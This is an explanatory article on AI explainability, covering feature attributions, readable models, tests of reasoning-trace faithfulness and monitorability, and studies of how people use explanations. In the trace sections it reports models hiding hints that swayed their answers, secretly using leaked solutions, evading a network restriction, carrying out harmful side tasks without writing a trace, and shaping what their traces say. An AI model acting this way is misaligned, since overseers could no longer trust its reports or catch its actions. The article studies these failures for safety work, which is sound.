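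*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used attributions to show that similar shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels. These models are often components of other systems, which may inherit the shortcuts. Even Rudin accepts that an explanation would have shown that one X-ray network relied on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine.

It is much harder to rule out a fault with attributions than to find a reason to suspect one. One suspicious word is enough to start an investigation, but a list of sensible features may come from a method whose output does not depend on the network, or one that averages out the effects that matter. A bank should not offer a SHAP value of zero for religion as proof that its network does not use religion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to people using a method for a question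 it was not designed to answer. The table shows how stating the question first can help.

| Question | What an attribution can contribute | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network use text markers on X-rays? | A highlighted marker is a reason to investigate | Cover the markers and compare the readings |
| Would a slightly higher income help this applicant? | A gradient can answer this if the change is small enough | Enter the higher income |
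| Would she still qualify with much more debt? | Shapley values cannot settle this | Enter the higher debt |
| Does the network ignore religion? | A large value is a warning, but zero is no reassurance | Change only the applicant's religion, on many applications |

Attributions save the most work when there are too many possible edits to try them all. A developer with 10,000 words to investigate can start with the 20 that LIME ranks highest.

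### Models simple enough to read

Rudin would rather avoid separate explanations altogether, because any explanation simpler than the model it describes must be wrong somewhere.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for

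- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else, and they are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can see that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge and can consider it separately. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know that.

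This comparison is weaker evidence against opaque learned systems than it appears, since experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. But Rudin also reports that readable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about as well as standard ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find and correct errors in that data.

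The readable pneumonia model that Caruana's team built also did as well as the neural networks. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network for tabular data that matched XGBoost, a strong opaque method, on two data sets and did slightly worse on three. Rudin suggests that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable models are, which would show what they gain by using an opaque one.

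Readable models do well when the data consist of a few meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. A language model receives a string of words whose meaning depends on order and context, and nobody knows a short list of rules for writing a letter or repairing a program. No one has built a capable language model that a person could read from start to finish.

Developers can make part of one readable, though. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Just before its output, it has a layer of concepts that people can recognise, such as politics or a formal tone, from a library of more than 33,000. The score for each possible word is exactly

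score = sum of the concepts' contributions + a remainder

so nobody has to estimate the contributions afterwards. Training also hides some of the words, which means that removing a word to test its effect does not give the model an unfamiliar kind of input. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that developers trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

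A user can see how much the concept "sports" contributed to a word, but not how billions of weights led the model to detect sports in the text. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The label "sports" may also be incomplete, because the concept might carry information about gender too. To check, a user could change "he" to "she" in a match report and see whether the contribution from "sports" changes.

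## Testing a written reasoning trace

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace may run to thousands of words and include steps, checks and revisions. A doctor who asks a model whether two drugs interact could read the trace to see which facts the model used. If the trace is faithful, it gives her far more detail about the model's process than a list of feature attributions would.

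### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it runs the network on the question and everything it has written so far. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, divide a trace into steps A₁ to Aₙ, followed by an answer Y. If q is the question, the probability of the whole text is

P(A₁ | q) × P(A₂ | q, A₁) × … × P(Y | q, A₁, …, Aₙ)

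Each step can therefore depend on all the steps before it, and the answer can depend on the whole trace.

Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pens and sells seven pens. Asked how many are left, a model might write "3 × 12 = 36" and then "36 − 7 = 29". The written 36 is part of the network's input when it works out 29. Writing down intermediate results matters more in longer problems, because a network has a fixed number of layers and can do only a limited amount of calculation per token. Each written result lets the network continue the calculation from there the next time it runs. The trace is then part of the calculation, which is the main reason to expect it to contain process information.

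However, an answer can depend on a trace without depending on the steps that seem to justify it. For example, a trace might repeat a professor's opinion and then work through the problem, but the answer might follow the opinion instead of the working. Liu and colleagues consider a trace less faithful the more the model depends on earlier text that doesn't logically support the next step, rather than on steps that do. On mathematical and multi-step questions, this measure was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether answers were correct, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model reached it by the steps it wrote.

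### What a trace can leave out

A model does billions of calculations for each token and may never write about most of them. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave seven models maths problems, many of which had no solution, and the models often made one up. The researchers trained one classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a problem was solvable, and another to predict from them whether the model would treat the problem as solvable in writing. The second classifier's output differed more between made-up solutions and honest refusals than the first's did. This suggests that a model can hold information about a problem that its text contradicts, although the first classifier was only moderately accurate for some models.

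Xiros and colleagues also describe a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used a model's activations to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions, made before the model had written any of its trace, were as good as those of another model that read the whole trace.

Training does little to encourage models to write complete accounts of their reasoning. Developers often reward a model for its final answer, which reinforces any text that helps it get the answer right, whether or not a person could follow it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Richard Young, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers used such rewards without first training it on examples of good reasoning. Its traces mixed languages and were hard to read. Rewarding traces that look good may not fix this, because a model might learn to write more agreeable traces without changing how it reaches its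 answers.

Users of many commercial models see a summary of the trace instead of the raw text, and the summary can omit influences that the trace mentions. Suppose the raw traces mention an influence in 70% of the cases where it mattered, and the summaries keep 80% of those mentions. Users will then see the influence mentioned in 56% of those cases. A summary can also turn confused notes into smooth prose, so users can infer little about the trace from the summary's clarity.

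### Planting a hint

The hint test is a version of the omission test in which the tester knows what the explanation should include because she supplied the hint.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint as a reason.

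The result is usually a single rate:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the trace acknowledges the hint / all switches

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer influenced models even when their traces never mentioned the cues. In 2025, Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models trained to write long traces. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

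These studies covered only a few models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions from general exams and graduate-level science. Five kinds of written hint led the models to switch answers 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of these switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

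| Hint | What the model reads | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question contains an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Leaked key | Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

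A model's size barely predicted its rate. QwQ-32B scored 56.3% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0%, though both have about 32 billion parameters. A hospital cannot assume that a larger or newer model will write more faithful traces.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study, but this does not show that it became more faithful. Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

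Some switches may also be accidents, because a model can give different answers to the same question. With the hint about an earlier answer, there were 650 switches in 5,976 runs. If the models would have moved to the hinted option by chance in 2% of runs, about 120 of those switches had nothing to do with the hint, and a faithful trace would not cite the hint as the reason for them. Leaving them out could raise the rate from 35.5% to about 44%. Young set the models to favour the most probable token each time, which reduces such accidents. A tester can measure how many remain by asking each question several times without the hint.

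The test also needs hints that influence the model's answers. Anthropic left a related group of tests out of its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 because the interventions had changed recent Claude models' behaviour too little for the results to be informative. A model that ignores an obvious hint may still respond to influences the testers did not think to include.

### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement

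Suppose a trace mentions that a professor favours option B, then works through the question and arrives at B. A search for the word "professor" would count this as an acknowledgement. A stricter judge would count it only if the trace presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 switches in three ways. The first method searched for set phrases. The second used the same search, then had a panel of three language models judge the traces with no match. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace by the stricter standard.

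| Model | Phrase search | Search and panel | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when the panel helped to score the traces, but seventh when Sonnet 4 helped instead. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third with the same change. A buyer comparing published rates could therefore choose a different model depending on how the traces were scored.

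The methods differed most on the professor's opinion. The search and panel accepted 883 traces that Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that Sonnet 4 accepted. The methods agreed on 56.5% of the cases involving the professor's opinion. Two scorers accepting traces at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 54%.

Young does not claim that any of the three methods is correct. But the stricter standard seems closer to faithfulness, because the tester already has evidence that the hint changed the answer. A trace that mentions the professor in passing but presents the answer as independently derived gives the wrong reason for it. The looser standard suits someone who only wants to know whether a suspicious hint was present.

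Even a strict judge can misclassify traces, because those that leave out the real cause often read much like those that include it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to separate faithful from unfaithful traces by reading the text alone. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of trace, so guessing would score 0.5. On traces from the model Qwen3, the judge scored between 0.44 and 0.67 on five data sets. A method that also used activations averaged about 0.75.

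### Traces and final answers

Someone who reads only the final answer will miss even more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option suggested by a hint, and searched the traces and answers separately for keywords linked to the hints.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
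| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In GPT-OSS-120B's 819 cases, 93.0% of the traces contained a keyword and none of the answers did. With Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of cases had a keyword in the trace but not the answer. These figures are rough because the keywords for some hints included ordinary words, such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a model could use without referring to the hint. The figures also come from essentially the same set of responses as Young's other two studies, so the three studies do not independently confirm each other.

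The gap may have an innocent explanation, since a short exam answer doesn't normally describe everything the writer considered. Young suggests that training on final answers caused the gap, but did not test this.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 programming tasks whose solutions had been left somewhere in the files. In a small sample, the model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A manager needs more than the model's final message to know whether it solved the problem or copied the solution.

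### Editing the trace

While the hint test checks whether a trace leaves out a cause, the intervention test checks whether the written steps affect the answer. The tester edits the trace, has the model continue from the edited version, and compares the new answer with the original. In the example of the shop with 36 pens, the tester could make three kinds of edit.

| Edit | Example | Expected result if the model uses the written steps |
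|---|---|---|
| Cut | Stop after "3 × 12 = 36" and ask for the answer at once | More errors, especially on long problems |
| Corrupt | Change 36 to 38 | The answer changes from 29 to 31 |
| Paraphrase | Replace "3 × 12 = 36" with "three dozen is 36" | The answer stays the same |

If the model still answers 29 after the corruption, it may have worked out the answer without using the written steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The tester should read what the model writes after the edit. If it goes on to write "38 − 7 = 29", it did not get its answer from that step.

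Cutting a trace short gives similarly ambiguous results. If the answer stays the same without the last third of the trace, the model may have already finished the calculation and used that third to check it. An unchanged answer is more informative when only the first line is kept, because the model then has little written reasoning to use.

If paraphrasing the trace changes the answer, the model may be responding to the exact wording, or to something in the text other than its ordinary meaning. A person who reads the trace for its meaning would then misunderstand its role in producing the answer.

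Lanham and colleagues used all three kinds of edit on Claude models in 2023. The answers depended on the traces much more for some tasks than for others, and models sometimes answered correctly even after the researchers disrupted the reasoning. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to measure faithfulness separately for each task. A model may rely on its trace for a tax calculation but answer a question about a capital city from memory and then write reasons for that answer.

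If editing a step changes the answer, that step matters, but the trace may still be incomplete. The model could rely on the figure 36 and also on a professor's opinion that the trace never mentions. The tester needs both tests to detect this.

Many users cannot run the intervention test because they cannot edit the trace and make the model continue from it. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic generally no longer lets outside users write the beginning of a reply for its models to complete. A hospital that needs this test may have to choose an open-weight model or ask the supplier to run it.

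### Useful to a monitor

A monitor, meaning a person or program that looks for signs of trouble in a trace, needs much less than a complete account of what influenced an answer. If the trace includes a plan to delete a customer's files, the monitor can stop the model without knowing what else affected its decision.

The main reply to the low rates in hint tests is that traces can be informative even when they are not fully faithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued this in August 2025. Korbak and colleagues, also in 2025, called monitoring traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect a behaviour of interest from a model's trace.

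The argument is most convincing for tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing. Copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing about it. Planning a series of actions that depend on each other may take far more calculation than the network can do between two tokens. If so, the model has to write down intermediate results, and a monitor can look for them.

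Monitors have found useful evidence in traces. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model had evaded a network restriction to reach blocked content. The trace included a remark that this might count as evading security controls. That remark was reason enough to investigate, even if the trace didn't fully account for the model's motives. Such cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored.

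Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 maths and physics problems that have only a few known ways to solve them. When it answered correctly, another model checked whether the trace contained one of those methods. Mythos 5's traces were about as informative as those of earlier Claude models. The test gives good evidence about whether traces include the steps the model probably needed, but it does not show whether they also include influences that the model had no need to write down.

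Models also differ in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 before its release and found that the model could often carry out both an assigned task and a harmful side task without writing a reasoning trace, although its harmful actions were then often less subtle. A monitor that worked well on an older model may therefore miss things in a more capable one.

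A trace is also weaker evidence if the model can control what it writes there. The Institute gave models instructions about their traces, such as to avoid a certain word. Mythos 5 succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 78% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that could not control its trace would find it harder to leave out something incriminating, although following such an instruction is not the same as hiding a plan.

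If training rewards or punishes what a model writes in its trace, the model may learn to omit a bad reason while still acting on it. Anthropic reported that technical errors had exposed Mythos 5's traces to such rewards or punishments in a small fraction of its training. The Institute concluded that the model would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was harder to monitor than its recent Opus models, but considered it similar to Mythos Preview or slightly easier to monitor.

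### Traces that are hard to read

A monitor also has to be able to understand the trace. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's traces were denser than those of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrases. A few passages were almost completely illegible. In the worst, from a card puzzle late in training, the model began in ordinary English and drifted into strings of card symbols, arrows, emojis and invented shorthand. The model usually returned to a more normal style shortly before it replied to a person or used a tool.

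A reasoning trace that people cannot read may still help the model, just as a mathematician's private notes can contain every step of a proof and be unreadable to a colleague. But a trace that nobody understands is no use as process information. Asking another model to translate it creates the same problem as a summary, because the reader then has to trust the translation.

In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5's traces were clearly less legible than those of three earlier Claude models, but they scored similarly to two of the models on faithfulness and better than the third. Legibility and faithfulness can therefore change separately, though Anthropic measures faithfulness narrowly. Its September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 defines an unfaithful trace as one that would surprise, in an important way, a person who had seen only the model's visible output, so a trace could get a perfect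 score even if both it and the answer omitted the real cause of the answer.

Mythos 5.1's traces were more legible than Mythos 5's, though slightly less legible than those of Claude Opus 5, so the trend is not a steady decline. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models. This helps users, but a model can write a clear reply after an unreadable trace.

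### Reading one trace

Like an attribution, a trace is better for revealing a problem than for ruling one out. If a lending model's trace mentions an applicant's religion, the bank should investigate, even though the remark may not have affected the decision. A trace that doesn't mention religion is only weak evidence that religion played no part.

How much less depends on the acknowledgement rate. Suppose a hint appears in 1,000 questions and changes 300 of the answers. If the model's traces acknowledge it in 70% of those cases, 90 of the changed answers will come with no acknowledgement. Suppose also that the traces never credit the hint when it has no effect. There will then be 790 traces without an acknowledgement, and the chance that the hint changed the answer in one of them is

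90 / 790 ≈ 11%

Silence has lowered the probability from 30% to 11%. With an acknowledgement rate of 40%, the probability would be 180 / 880, or about 20%. The bank could make this calculation only for a hint it had tested, because it does not know the acknowledgement rate for an influence that nobody has thought of.

| What the reader finds | What she may infer | What she may not infer |
|---|---|---|
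| A suspicious reason or plan | Someone should check it | It caused the answer |
| No mention of a tested influence | That influence is less likely | It played no part |
| Clear steps and a correct answer | The steps may deserve checking as an argument | The model reached the answer that way |
| An answer that changes when she edits a step | The written step affects the answer | The trace includes every cause |

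A trace can also be valuable without being faithful. If a model recommends a dose and shows the calculation, a doctor can check the patient's weight, the formula and the arithmetic. A sound calculation supports the dose even if the model chose it in some other way. But that support comes from her check, which gives her no reason to expect the model to use the same method for the next patient. She would have to check the next calculation too.

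## How people use explanations and reasoning traces

A doctor who sees a model's dose calculation might check it, or she might find it reassuring and accept the dose. Experiments on explanations therefore need to distinguish between people accepting more of a system's answers, right and wrong alike, and people getting better at telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Only the second effect shows that an explanation has given them useful information.

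### Acceptance and discrimination

Suppose a share r of a system's answers are right, and that people accept a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of answers they judge correctly is

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

If an explanation raises a and b by the same amount d, accuracy changes by

d × (2r − 1)

Suppose people accept a system's correct answers at rate a and its wrong answers at rate b. If the system is right 87% of the time, an explanation that raises both rates by 10 percentage points will make people's decisions 7.4 points more accurate, even though they have learned nothing about which answers are wrong. The same explanation will not change their accuracy if the system is right half the time. Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation informs people, unless researchers report a and b separately. The gap a − b is a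 simple measure of how well people distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, although it is necessarily small when they accept almost everything or almost nothing.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations had improved people's decisions in earlier studies, but that in every study the AI would have done better alone. In one, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with an AI that explained itself. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its suggestions.

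*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a more extreme case, an experiment in which the advice was always correct. People could only gain by accepting more of it, so the study could not measure over-reliance, a limitation its authors acknowledge.

### Highlighted words and heat maps

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that accepting its answers blindly would be a poor strategy. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some participants saw its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation for a review was usually words highlighted by LIME. The explanations for the logic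 questions were short arguments that a researcher adapted from a textbook or wrote from scratch.

People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people working alone. With highlighted words added, accuracy was 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

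Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Most people working alone found those reviews easy, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. An explanation for a wrong answer may do less harm when people can already recognise the mistake.

The researchers also tried explanations in which a person had picked out a convincing phrase from the review for each possible label. These plausible but unfaithful explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either.

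Clinicians had similar difficulty with a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, based on descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

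| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps explaining its predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. To use this clue, a clinician had to realise that the model was treating low bone density as a sign of age, and then decide to ignore its prediction.

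Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

Heat maps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. The second increase was not statistically significant.

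### Errors people notice in written reasoning

Written reasoning might be easier to criticise than a heat map, because readers can look for a false statement or a missing step. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting errors in step-by-step explanations of moral judgements. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's explanation and verdict. Some explanations had no planted error, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves, or included an invented detail.

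| Explanation | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 15% of people reported an error where the researchers had planted none, so the detection rates overstate how well people could tell good reasoning from bad. The detection rates exceeded that 15% by about 24 percentage points for missing steps, 54 for contradictions and 51 for invented details. Missing steps are harder to notice because people have to think of something that isn't on the page. Some steps may also have seemed too obvious to need stating.

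Trust fell by about a point on the seven-point scale when an error was easy to see, and by a smaller but still statistically significant 0.37 when steps were missing. Trust averaged 1.99 when people reported a planted error and 3.12 when they missed one, which is close to the figure for reasoning with no planted error. People trusted the system less when they noticed a mistake, so the paper's summary that users often trust an explanation regardless of its flaws is too strong.

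However, people's views of the verdict also affected whether they reported an error. For explanations with no planted error, 4% of people reported one when the verdict matched the label in a standard set of moral scenarios, and 27% did when it didn't match. For explanations with a planted contradiction, the figures were 55% and 82%.

The gap between contradictory and error-free explanations was therefore 51 points for verdicts that most people would accept and 55 for verdicts that most people would reject. Participants were more likely to report errors when the verdict was one most people would reject, but they were hardly better at finding them. The verdict also had a large effect on trust. Participants gave an average trust rating of 3.10 when a contradictory explanation came with a verdict most people would accept, compared with 1.97 when an error-free explanation came with one most would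 reject. People who say they would trust a system after reading its reasoning may mainly be saying that they like its answer.

Tone had a smaller effect. People reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with cautious wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording, although their trust was about the same. These averages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, without making real errors harder to recognise.

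Missing steps may be the most important weakness in practice, because they were the most common kind of error in one study and are the kind readers are least likely to notice. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify explanations from six models, and it identified missing steps in roughly 56–68% of them.

### When people know something the model does not

A hiring manager who has met a candidate may know something that isn't in the file. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied how a model's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge. They asked 752 people to predict whether an employer would hire each candidate in a series, and paid them for correct predictions.

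Participants first studied ten past hiring decisions. For each new candidate, they made a prediction, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then made a final prediction. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the model had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the correct answer. The researchers told them that the model did not have this rating.

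One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the extra rating | Agreement with the extra rating | Accuracy gain from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

All three groups agreed with the model less once they had more information than the model, but agreement fell less in the groups that saw reasoning. Accuracy also improved less in those groups, and both differences were statistically significant. Longer reasoning did not lead to significantly more agreement than the brief version, which suggests that a company cannot solve the problem just by shortening the reasoning.

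Each accuracy gain is the difference between the first and second halves of the experiment. According to the researchers, showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, which makes sense because the model was then more accurate than people working alone and agreeing with it was usually wise. Some of the smaller gain with reasoning shown may therefore come from a higher starting point instead of worse final decisions. The agreement rates combine right and wrong recommendations, so they cannot show how well people told the two apart.

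The main finding is still a reason for caution, because the model's reasoning made people more likely to agree with the model even though they knew it lacked an important fact. The task was artificial, however. An experienced recruiter might be more confident in her own judgement, but she might also be more easily impressed by reasoning in the language of her profession.

### Right and wrong answers with a trace

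Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They recruited high school graduates, who knew some maths, physics and chemistry but generally could not solve the study's difficult engineering entrance exam questions. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

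The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
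| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, and for accuracy. Because half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers they accepted is

b = recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy

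People who saw answers alone accepted about 53% of the wrong ones (0.609 + 1 − 2 × 0.538), and people who also saw traces accepted about 55% (0.760 + 1 − 2 × 0.604). On either set of figures, people who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and almost the same share of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not an answer is correct. Their figures for traces do not support this. If traces had only persuaded people, acceptance of wrong answers should also have risen, but it did not.

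The paper also reports that traces increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its results, false trust was lower with traces (41.9%) than with answers alone (47.3%). The researchers suggest that false trust was high for answers alone because participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That may be true, but it implies that the traces helped.

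The study is too small to show that traces helped. Each percentage in the table comes from 96 or 100 judgements. The gap was 14.8 points wider with traces, but a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a 95% interval from about −4 to 34 points. A study would need more than 80 people per condition to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of this size, and more still if some people tend to accept everything.

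The published statistical tests do not settle the question either, because they compare each condition with the one that showed arguments on both sides and never compare traces with answers alone. People who saw traces and people who saw both sides were almost equally accurate (p = 0.93) and did not differ significantly in how often they accepted right answers (p = 0.07) or wrong answers (p = 0.14).

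Showing people arguments on both sides has somewhat better support. People who saw them were significantly more accurate than people who saw only answers (p = 0.03), and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only an argument for the answer (p = 0.02). But in a simpler comparison in the same paper, accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with answers alone, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes no improvement. The strongest case for arguments on both sides is that people accepted fewer wrong answers than they did with no explanation, whereas the improvement with traces came almost entirely from accepting more right answers.

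This difference could matter a lot to a hospital. If a wrong dose is much more dangerous than a delay, doctors may benefit more from arguments that lead them to question both good and bad answers. A student who can safely try a wrong answer may prefer the trace.

The results may also change when a model makes fewer mistakes. If a model were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the trace condition, they would judge only about 74% of its answers correctly, compared with 95% if they accepted every answer. In practice, people would probably accept such a model's answers more readily, but they might then miss most of its mistakes.

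### Feeling that an explanation helps

Participants in the same study also said whether each explanation helped them understand how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer. They were most likely to say yes for arguments in favour of an answer (83.0%, compared with 56.5% for the traces), even though these arguments could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

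The published percentages also allow a calculation of how people judged answers when they did or did not find the trace helpful.

| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | About 89% | About 84% |
| Not helpful | About 53% | About 22% |

People accepted almost every answer when they found its trace helpful, and were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they did not. Traces may be most useful when something in them makes the reader suspicious. However, people rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

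What doctors say about explanations may be poor evidence of how they use them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions influenced their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations changed what they prescribed.

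Research on explanations and trust often relies on ratings like these. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This correlation cannot show whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones, because explanations that made everyone trust every answer would also strengthen it.

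### Making mistakes easier to find

People may accept wrong answers because checking takes too much effort. If a check always finds a mistake, it is worth doing when

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong and each mistake costs $20. Checking an answer is worth up to $2. If a check takes $3 worth of a person's time, accepting the answer unchecked is reasonable. An explanation that reduces the cost of checking to 50 cents makes the check worthwhile. But if only 1% of the answers are wrong, checking is worth at most 20 cents, so even a 50-cent check costs too much.

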